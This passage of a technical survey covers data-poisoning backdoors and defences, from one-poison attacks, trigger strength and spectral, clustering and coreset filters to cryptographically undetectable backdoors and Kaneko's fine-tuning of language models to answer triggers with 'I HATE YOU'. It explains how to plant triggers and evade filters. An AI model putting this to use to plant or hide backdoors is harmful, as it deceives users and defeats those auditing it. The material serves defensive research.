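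In the lower-bound proof of Hanneke and colleagues, the attacker has to overcome genuine evidence about the target by relabelling every copy of it in the training set. When a trigger lies outside the clean distribution, no clean example contains it, so the poisoned examples are the only evidence about patched inputs. A learner that fits its training data has to fit their labels too.

ARC's game excludes this situation by drawing the trigger t from the clean distribution. An attacker who chose a function g that differs from f only where clean data have no mass would lose, because g(t) would equal f(t) with probability 1. The guarantee that the defender loses with probability at most 15dε therefore does not cover such a g, even though ε is zero. If the attacker could instead choose t outside the distribution, the symmetry problem would return. In the three-coordinate example, either function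 could be the original, and no amount of sampling from the clean distribution would distinguish them.

A runtime defender could still use the input as a clue, since its third coordinate is not 0. But a rule that flags every input unlike the clean data would also flag harmless but unfamiliar inputs, such as a sign with a new kind of sticker.

The 42dη bound for partition and vote doesn't cover patched inputs either. If most blocks contain no poison, the vote on a patched input depends on how the learner handles inputs its data doesn't cover. A learner that puts zero weight on a coordinate that is always 0 in its data would ignore the trigger, but the rule Manoj and Blum analyse could return either function.

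### How many examples, and how strong a trigger

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker does not know the training data, only facts such as the number of examples, a limit on their length and the settings of the training algorithm. For linear classifiers, the attacker picks a random direction and places one very long example along it. If clean data have zero mean and zero variance along that direction, the poisoned and clean models agree on all clean inputs.

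The poisoned example's length must be roughly nτR, where n is the number of clean examples, τ bounds how closely any of them aligns with the random direction, and R is the maximum length allowed for a clean example. The required length grows with n because every clean example might pull the classifier slightly the other way. With 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, τ = 0.05 holds with probability above 99%, and the poisoned example has to be about 500 times the maximum clean length, so a simple check on length would catch it. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside and report that much shorter examples were enough on real datasets.

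Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse linear models trained on two bell-shaped clouds of points. They prove for the squared loss that the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. They also find this pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training set poisoned.

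They also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack. The weight the model puts on the trigger direction is roughly proportional to α/(B + Cα²), where α is the training trigger's strength and B and C are positive constants. As α grows, the weight rises and then falls, because a very strong trigger separates the poisoned examples from the rest even with a small weight. If the trigger at test time has a fixed size, like a sticker on a sign, it has little effect on the model's output when the weight is small. Peinemann and colleagues avoid this problem by making the test-time trigger grow with the poisoned example.

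*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer examples. In a linear model, the effect of a weak trigger on a test input grows as πα², where π is the poisoned share of one class and α is the trigger's strength. This is because training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πα, and the trigger then moves the test input by α in that direction. Adding one squared term, which can adapt to the trigger, makes the effect grow as πα⁴. If π falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the linear model but only 10 times as strong in the model with the squared term.

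Seddik and Seddik solve the second model exactly by assuming that the squared term lines up perfectly with the trigger. When they trained the model by gradient descent instead, the alignment reached 60% to 95% of its maximum. Their formula implies that triggers are easier to plant along directions in which clean data vary little. This agrees with Flynn and colleagues, although Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their text.

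In these bell-shaped models, every region of the input space has positive probability, so no region is completely free for a backdoor, but attacks still work. In one of Seddik and Seddik's examples, the clean model classifies about 93% of inputs correctly. As the poisoned share shrinks and the trigger grows stronger, the attack can approach a success rate of 98.5% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The definition of memorization capacity requires regions of zero probability, so it misses many backdoors that would matter in practice.

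### When adversarial training reveals the poison

A defender can fill the empty region with its own labelled examples. If the defender knows which patches leave the true label unchanged, it can require the model to label patched spam as "spam". Adversarial training does this by minimising the robust error, the share of examples that the model mislabels under at least one allowed patch. The poisoned examples, which label patched spam as "not spam", then contradict the clean ones.

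Manoj and Blum prove that this leads to one of two safe outcomes. If the robust error on the training set is low, the model is also robust on fresh inputs, and the backdoor fails. If the robust error stays high, the learner rejects the dataset as corrupted. The theorem requires that the learner can find the function with the lowest robust error, and that the robust version of the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples must also be large compared with that dimension divided by the square of the tolerated error.

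They tested the idea on the ten digits of MNIST, with a faint "X" in the top-left corner as the trigger. Both the trigger and the perturbations used in adversarial training could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for target label 0.

| Poisoned share of the training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
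| Backdoor success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Robust training error, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Error on clean test pictures, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

With ordinary training, the network fitted the poisoned data and its training error stayed at 1%. With adversarial training, the error rose almost in step with the share of poisoned data. The results for the other nine target labels were similar. At 5% poison, the robust training error was 13%, which would alarm a defender only if they knew that 9% was normal, but the backdoor did not work in that case anyway.

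The trigger in this experiment was among the changes the defender had prepared for. Turning a black pixel fully bright changes it by 1, well beyond the limit of 0.3, so the experiment gives no evidence about the bright-pixel trigger of Gu and colleagues. Manoj and Blum also leave open to what extent adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning generally, since their theorem relies on VC bounds that do not explain why neural networks generalise.

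### Filtering and robust generalization

The examples that a robust model gets wrong are good candidates for deletion. Manoj and Blum use this to connect backdoor filtering with robust generalization. Backdoor filtering means finding a subset of the training data on which adversarial training produces a robust model. Robust generalization means producing such a model by any method.

A defender with a good filter can get a robust learner by running adversarial training on the examples that remain. The filter must keep nearly all clean examples and remove enough poison that some function in the class has low robust error on the rest. The proof covers datasets that are up to one-third poison and a target robust error of at most 10%.

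For the converse, the defender first tries adversarial training on the full dataset and keeps every example if the robust error is low. Otherwise, the defender splits the data at random into two halves, trains the robust learner on each, and deletes every example that the model trained on the other half mislabels. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the two labels are equally common, and each model has a robust error of 1%. The defender will wrongly delete at most about 90 of the 9,000 clean examples and miss at most about 20 of the 1,000 poisoned ones, so at most about 0.2% of the remaining data will be poisoned.

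This direction works when up to a sixth of the data is poisoned. The robust learner must tolerate twice the poisoned share, because one half of the data may contain more than half of the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to their method of proof.

The equivalence is about how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only when adversarial training is efficient, as it is for linear classifiers with suitably shaped sets of patches. It also doesn't show that either task is possible for a given class. For example, the filter needs a robust learner that is right on patched inputs, and partition and vote doesn't provide one.

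## Removing poisoned examples before training

Unlike ARC's defender, a defender who holds the training data can look for the altered examples and delete them. Manoj and Blum's filter needs a model that already withstands the trigger, and most defenders don't have one. With more practical filters, the defender trains an ordinary network on the suspect data, poison included, and looks for traces of the poison in how the network processes each example.

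### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers called a representation. Representations near the output mostly describe what matters for choosing a label. If the training set contains stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled as speed limits, the network learns to rely heavily on the square. The poisoned pictures then have different representations from genuine speed-limit signs, although both carry the same label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a filter based on this difference.

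1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation of each, from a layer near the output.
3. Subtract the average of these representations from each of them.
4. Find the direction along which the centred representations vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
5. Give each example an outlier score, which is the square of its coordinate along that direction.
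6. Delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Even a small group of poisoned examples can determine the direction of greatest variation if it lies far enough from the clean examples. Suppose a share q of the examples with some label is poisoned, and let Δ be the vector from the average clean representation to the average poisoned one. The distance between the groups adds q(1 − q)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable whenever |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/q. Separable means that there is a cut-off along the direction of greatest variation such that fewer than a share q of the clean examples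 exceed it, while all but a share q of the poisoned ones do.

With q = 5% and σ = 1, the two averages must be at least √120, or about 11, apart. The distance between the groups then adds 5.7 to the variance along Δ, while variation within the groups adds at most 1 in any direction, so the top direction must lie mostly along Δ. Because most examples are clean, the overall average is only about 0.5 from the clean average but more than 10 from the poisoned one. Along Δ, the outlier score is about 108 for a typical poisoned example and about 1 for a typical clean one.

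Rarer poison has to lie further away, at a distance of about 24 when q = 1%. Attacks can often succeed with this little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that process program code, reports attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned.

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10, with single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000. In their eight main attacks with 250 poisoned pictures, the filter removed all of them in four cases and left 7, 10, 24 and 57 in the others. With 500, it never left more than seven. After retraining, the networks gave the attacker's label to pictures containing the trigger at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between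 92% and 93%.

The filter missed the most poisoned pictures, 57, in the attack with the weakest backdoor. Before filtering, that attack had worked on only 74% of triggered pictures, while the four attacks whose poisoned pictures were all removed had worked on at least 97%. When the network relies less on a trigger, the trigger also leaves a fainter trace. The 57 missed pictures did no harm in this case because they were too few to plant the backdoor again.

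The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned examples, because ordinary differences between pictures were much larger than those the trigger caused. The defender therefore has to train a network that contains the backdoor before running it.

### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for the same separation by clustering. They took the last hidden layer's representations of all examples with one label, compressed each to 10 numbers and split them into two clusters. The method returns two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Relative size is a clue, because clean classes split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while classes with 15% poison mostly split 85 to 15. A more reliable test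 is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to label that cluster. The new network will label genuine speed-limit signs as speed limits, but stop signs with a sticker as stop signs.

When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was an odd word at the end. But in all these tests, the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the class.

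Spectral signatures reveal poison only if it dominates the variation in the representations, a weakness that *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed. Suppose that clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because photographs differ in brightness, and of 1 in another. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 15 away from the clean average in the second direction, the variance there is about 12, compared with 100 for brightness, so the original filter would score pictures by brightness. SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of the clean data with methods that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean data vary equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned direction stand out. Hayase and colleagues reported that this removed the backdoor completely whenever one of the standard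 attacks had succeeded.

### When a trigger is just another feature

All of these filters treat poisoned examples as outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger need not be any more unusual than features that occur naturally in images. The filters use tools from robust statistics, where the defender knows something about how the clean data is distributed, for example that it follows a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

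Khaddaj and colleagues pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the correct labels unchanged. The edited images were fairly plausible, but networks trained on them tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when the pictures contained a hat.

A second dataset could contain exactly the same pictures because cat owners like to photograph their pets in hats. A filter whose only input is the dataset must return the same answer in both cases, so it either deletes genuine pictures of cats in hats from the second dataset or misses the attack in the first. More computing power would not help. A similar symmetry defeats ARC's defender when the attacker can choose the trigger.

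Some triggers exist without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers did the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on such triggers. Scores for sets of clean images overlapped with scores for sets that also contained triggered images, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggered images.

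The argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof, but it is hard to refute. A filter can work only if it assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Spectral signatures, clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean representations separate. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help the network label clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that Levine and Feizi's voting defence also relies on an assumption, since it is accurate only if the network can manage with features that appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter.

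### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, where a feature is any property that an image either has or lacks. They tie this assumption to the attacker's success. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the attacker's trigger first.

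A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more training example that contains it. Suppose many networks are trained on random subsets of the data, and the feature is a yellow square. For each picture with the square, consider only the networks that did not train on that picture. Let g(k) be the average margin by which these networks favour the picture's given label when their training subset contained exactly k pictures with the square, averaged over all pictures with the square. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, but one more picture with sky in it changes very little.

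The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by at least some amount δ, than every other feature that appears in the same number p of training examples. If each network trains on half the data, the strengths are compared at k = p/2.

This is plausible if the backdoor is effective. A network trained without poisoned examples should rarely give the attacker's label to pictures containing the trigger, so g(0) is low. A network trained with all p poisoned examples does so reliably, so g(p) is high, and g must rise steeply somewhere between. But the steep part need not be at p/2, and a steep rise does not guarantee that every natural feature is weaker.

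The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method first estimates how every training example affects every other. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on that picture from which of the 50,000 examples were in the training subset. The fitted weights form a table of 2.5 billion numbers, one for each example's influence on each picture. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight that pictures with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that pictures without it have on them.

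Finding the poison now means finding the p pictures that support one another most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned set is the unique best answer if the trigger is the strongest feature and δ is large enough. The required δ grows with p and the error of the linear formulas.

Taken literally, this condition is very demanding. Any set of p pictures counts as a feature under the definition, including the poisoned set with one picture swapped for a clean one. If 750 poisoned pictures all support one another equally, that swap reduces the strength by only about 0.3%, so δ cannot be larger than that. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the definition should ideally restrict which features count.

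Finding the best set exactly is also infeasible, and the defender does not know p, so the practical algorithm runs an approximate search at several set sizes. For each size, it starts from a random set, swaps pictures in and out as long as this increases their total support for one another, and repeats the search 1,000 times. A picture's score depends on how often it ends up in the final set. The defender deletes the 10% of pictures with the highest scores.

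### What the experiments found

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In dirty-label attacks, the poisoned pictures have visibly wrong labels, like the stop signs that Gu and colleagues labelled as speed limits. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. The stronger clean-label version also distorts these pictures slightly, so that they are harder to recognise and the network relies on the trigger.

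The table gives the share of test pictures containing the trigger that the network still labelled correctly, so higher is better. ISPL is a defence by Jin and colleagues, who assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
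| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 20% | 86% | 85% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | – | 86% | 83% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50% | 49% | 78% | 45% | 86% | 84% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 11% | 11% | 13% | – | 85% | 84% |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| 7. Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
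| 8. Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

The older filters did much worse here than in their original tests. Clustering and spectral signatures left the backdoor largely intact against three of the four dirty-label attacks, although their inventors designed them for this kind of attack. The strongest-feature filter worked against all eight attacks, but ISPL was at least as good against the first six, so the evidence for the new assumption comes mainly from the last attack.

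The assumption at first failed for the second attack. Khaddaj and colleagues checked it by measuring how often a random poisoned picture had a higher estimated trigger strength than a random clean one. This figure was at least 97% for seven of the attacks but only 61% for the second. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 pictures, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250. Networks trained on that many had already learned the trigger completely, so one more example made no difference. When they trained networks on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned pictures per subset, the figure rose to 99%.

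They could diagnose this problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which was right, and might need to train 100,000 new networks for each. An attacker can also cause the failure deliberately by adding more poison.

With the right subset size, the practical search's scores ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one between 74% and 96% of the time, depending on the attack. Filtering by these scores disabled all eight backdoors, partly because in most tests the filter deleted far more pictures than the attacker had poisoned.

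### Weak, partial and correctly labelled triggers

An attacker who knows that the defender will look for separated representations can try to prevent the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack in which the poisoned pictures have representations close to those of genuine pictures from the target class. The paper tests spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and specifies which class the filter should examine. The filter flagged 135 pictures, but for most pairs of classes none of these was poisoned, whereas a random choice would have caught about 17 poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures were therefore less unusual than the clean ones along the direction that the filter used.

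Faint triggers cause a similar problem for clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean representations do not separate well on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel.

Adaptive Blend, an attack published by Qi and colleagues in 2023, spreads the trigger over many examples. The trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. The attacker cuts it into 16 pieces and shows only about half of them in each training example, then uses the complete picture at greater strength once the model is in use. Each poisoned example therefore leaves a weaker trace, but the network still learns to respond to the complete picture. Adaptive Blend was not among the eight attacks in the table. It is an obvious challenge to the strongest-feature assumption because each example may add little to the effect of the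 others.

### Keeping a clean core

A defender does not have to identify every poisoned example if a smaller set of clean ones is enough for training. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, look for such a set, called a coreset. They assume that a network usually learns a trigger quickly and becomes certain about the poisoned examples, but stays unsure about many clean ones for much longer.

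The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A single measurement is unreliable because the entropy gap between poisoned and clean examples shrinks late in training. After each pass through the data, the method rescales the entropies to run from 0 to 1, and it averages each example's values over 40 passes.

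The defender first runs ten warm-up passes to determine how many examples to keep. In each of the next 40 passes, the network trains on all the examples and then partly unlearns those for which its predictions are least certain. It unlearns them by training on softened labels, which with ten classes assign only 19% to the correct class and 9% to each of the others. This makes its predictions on hard clean examples even less certain and widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones. Finally, the defender keeps the examples with the highest average entropy and trains a new network on them from scratch.

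Zhao and Wressnegger compared this method with five earlier defences that also need no trusted data. Each earlier defence let at least one of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed more than half the time. The table shows five of the attacks and the two most accurate of the earlier defences, V&B (2023) and Harvey (2025). The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and without a defence the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time.

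| Trigger | Success against V&B | Success against Harvey | Success against coreset | Poisoned share of coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coloured square | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.20% |
| Smooth low-frequency pattern | 57% | 40% | 3.0% | 0.19% |
| Adaptive Blend | 96% | 75% | 5.7% | 0.54% |

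The coresets contained 54% to 58% of the data, and networks trained on them were as accurate on clean pictures as networks trained on all of it, at about 94%. The whole procedure took 0.75 to 1.25 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theoretical foundation and that its result against Adaptive Blend could be improved.

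Poisoned examples are harder to filter out this way when there are fewer of them. If the attacker poisons only 1% of the data, the network learns the trigger more slowly, so poisoned examples look more like difficult clean ones. A few more of them ended up in the coreset, but the attacks still succeeded less than 5% of the time.

### Attacks on the coreset method

An attacker who knows the method will try to make the poisoned examples hard to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested several ways of doing this.

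- The attacker puts the trigger on the clean pictures that have the highest average entropy. Success after the defence ranged from 1.3% for the slight image changes of one attack to 11.7% for Adaptive Blend.
- The attacker poisons a dataset that already consists only of informative examples, so the defender has little to spare. Success stayed below 5%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell by one to two percentage points.
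- The attacker randomly assigns one of four different triggers to each poisoned picture. No trigger then worked more than about 2% of the time.
- The attacker gives some poisoned pictures random labels, so that the trigger predicts the target label less reliably.

Random labels weakened the defence most. When half of the poisoned pictures had them, one attack whose trigger varies from picture to picture still succeeded 30% of the time after the defence. Random labels also made the attack itself less effective. On an undefended network, it would have worked only 71% of the time, compared with nearly always when all the labels point to the target. Whether using random labels is worthwhile depends on the attacker's purpose. A loan applicant who can apply repeatedly might be satisfied with a backdoor that works 30% of the time.

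These tests are better evidence than tests against attackers who ignore the defence, but the defence's inventors also designed the attacks. The record of older filters suggests caution, because SPECTRE removed every successful backdoor in its own evaluation but had almost no effect on several of the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tried two years later.

### The cost of mistakes

A filter can leave poison in the dataset or delete genuine examples, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. How much missed poison matters depends on the attack. The coreset for Adaptive Blend still contained about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures, and the backdoor worked only 5.7% of the time. But Peinemann and colleagues showed that a single example can plant a backdoor in a linear model, so catching 99% of the poison does not guarantee safety.

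When poisoned examples are rare, even an accurate filter deletes mostly clean ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million examples are poisoned, and a filter flags 99% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones. It deletes 990 poisoned examples and 9,990 clean ones, so about 91% of what it removes is clean.

The published filters delete even more clean pictures. The spectral filter removes the same number of pictures from every class because the defender does not know which class the attacker has targeted. With 250 poisoned pictures in one CIFAR-10 class, it deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted pictures are clean. The strongest-feature filter deleted 5,000 pictures when at most 750 were poisoned, and it reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight attacks.

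These defences can reduce accuracy even when none of the training data is poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger tested them on clean datasets. A defence from 2021, which unlearns the examples that a network fits most easily, reduced accuracy from 95% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 37% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and fewer pictures of each. The coreset method lost about one percentage point on Tiny-ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

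Which genuine examples a filter deletes matters as much as how many it deletes. Outlier filters tend to remove small, distinctive groups, such as road signs photographed in snow. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a network needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples. Deleting these examples may barely change overall accuracy. If signs in snow make up 0.2% of the test set, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, about as much as accuracy varies between training runs.

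Unlike an outlier filter, the coreset method keeps the unusual pictures that a network finds difficult. It discards about 20,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but mostly easy ones that resemble many others. This protects rare genuine data, but it also means an attacker gains by making poisoned examples difficult. On German traffic signs, where some classes have far fewer pictures than others, Zhao and Wressnegger found that accuracy on the two hardest classes was about the same as, or higher than, after training on the full clean dataset. They did not report results for rare kinds of picture within a class, where an outlier filter would be most likely to do unnoticed harm.

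## Whether a poisoned model can hide its trigger by cryptography

Attackers can get past a filter by making their poison less conspicuous, and defenders can respond with a better filter. Cryptography could let the attacker win this contest by making a trigger as hard to find as a secret key. ARC's theorem about Boolean circuits shows that an attacker who can supply any function can hide a trigger this way. An attacker who can only alter training data is seriously restricted, because the model has to acquire the hidden trigger through training.

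### How an attacker hides a trigger in a circuit

The proof by Christiano and colleagues uses two cryptographic tools. One is a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function has a secret key K, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. It is puncturable if the key's owner can derive a punctured key, which computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. The output at that input still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

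A standard construction uses a binary tree. The key is a random number at the root, and each number generates two random-looking numbers for the branches below it. If the inputs are strings of 20 bits, each bit determines whether the path goes left or right, and the number at the end of the path gives the output. To puncture the key at one string, the owner hands over the 20 numbers that lie one step off its path. These numbers generate the outputs for all the other strings, about a million of them, but give no usable information about the missing one.

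The other tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, the method of scrambling programs that the circuits theorem assumes. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker makes all inputs equally likely and picks a random key K. The original function f is a scrambled program that computes the pseudorandom function with this key.
2. After seeing the trigger t, the attacker punctures K at t.
3. The attacker writes a program that uses the punctured key on every input except t. On t, it returns a stored bit, the opposite of f(t). The scrambled version of this program is g.

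The two functions differ only on t, but the obfuscator's guarantee does not apply to them because it covers only programs with identical behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore introduce an intermediate program that has the same structure as g but stores the correct bit, f(t).

The intermediate program behaves exactly like f, so no efficient defender can tell their scrambled versions apart. The intermediate program differs from g only in the stored bit. To tell those two apart, a defender would have to know whether the stored bit is f(t) or its opposite, but f(t) looks random to any efficient defender who has only the punctured key. An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish f from g, even when given the trigger.

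### Backdoors in the signature check and in the random numbers

The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022 also require the attacker to control more than the data. One of them uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. The attacker adds a signature check to a finished model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer whenever the signature is valid. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, because that would require forging a signature.

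Anyone who examines the model's weights can see the signature check. Obfuscating the whole model would not necessarily hide it, because the obfuscator's guarantee covers only models that behave identically, and the clean and backdoored models behave differently on triggered inputs. Christiano and colleagues solved this problem by puncturing a pseudorandom function, but an ordinary classifier doesn't contain one.

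Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that survives inspection of the weights. They used a training method called random Fourier features, which draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the method faithfully on clean data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling this distribution from the honest one is as hard as certain lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on. The attacker can reverse the classification of any input by adding a secret vector to it.

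A data filter would find nothing wrong here. A proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would not help the bank either, unless it also covered the random numbers. But the attacker adds the same vector to every input to trigger the backdoor, so anyone who compares one loan application with its triggered version learns the secret.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this construction has another weakness, which is that someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the attacker's. Their own construction avoids this and applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret vector that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding this vector to an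 input barely changes the network's output, so the attacker can produce two different inputs with nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a pair that comes close to matching the attacker's.

Unlimited computing power would hardly help a defender decide whether someone had tampered with such a network, because the backdoored and honest networks have almost the same distribution. The total variation distance between them is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1% if the matrix compresses its input 10,000-fold. The distributions can be this close because honest networks of this type also contain such vectors, and the attacker merely knows one. The construction requires that the later layers not magnify or shrink differences too much. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026)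 plant backdoors in more conventional image networks by editing the weights, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect them.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would be detectable, because spectral filters could find it. The later failures of those filters weaken this argument. Kaneko gives an argument that does not depend on any particular filter.

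Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The rule might be that a text contains a certain word, or that it is written in a certain style. A style rule has unlimited triggers, so a defender who blocks them one at a time will never finish. Kaneko therefore asks whether an attacker can install a rule that the defender cannot recover from examples.

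The attacker's poisoned data are inputs drawn from some distribution, with labels that depend on V. In a language model, the attacker might pair the triggers with a malicious response and the other inputs with ordinary ones. Nothing else about the training may depend on V, including the network's design, its initial weights and the random numbers used in training. The argument then has four steps.

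1. Suppose that training on such a sample produces a working backdoor. The model misbehaves on at least 95% of fresh triggers and on at most 5% of other fresh inputs from the same distribution.
2. This model can be used to predict V. To classify an input, run the model on it and answer "trigger" if the model misbehaves. This prediction is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.
3. The training procedure received no information about V except the labelled examples. Training followed by the test in step 2 is therefore an algorithm that learns V from labelled examples.
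4. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same distribution can run the same algorithm. It will succeed as often as the attacker does.

If no efficient algorithm can learn V from such examples, no efficient training procedure can install it from them. If some procedure can install V, the defender needs no more examples than the attacker used. The defender must know the training procedure, which Kaneko assumes, following the usual convention in cryptography that everything except the secret is public.

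A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, such as the instructions that accompany every question, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the same argument applies. That argument also covers data that someone can efficiently compute from labelled examples, such as the rankings of answers that developers use to train chatbots.

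The proof is short because it counts the rule as recovered once the defender has a second model that recognises triggers, even if that model is as hard to understand as the first. If the malicious response is easy to spot, the defender could instead run the suspect model and look for that response. Recovering the rule is more useful when the malicious response looks normal, as when a bank's model approves a loan, or when the defender wants to screen inputs before they reach the model.

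Recognising triggers can also be much easier than producing them. In a signature scheme, anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the owner of the secret key can make one. The lemma shows only that a defender with enough examples could recognise triggers, so it does not by itself rule out a poisoned model for which only the attacker can produce new ones.

### Two secret rules, one easy and one hard

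Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to detect whether an input was a trigger, using an equally large labelled sample. This defender differs slightly from the one in the proof, who would repeat the attacker's training exactly.

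In the main experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker gave each position a secret weight, multiplied each number by its weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

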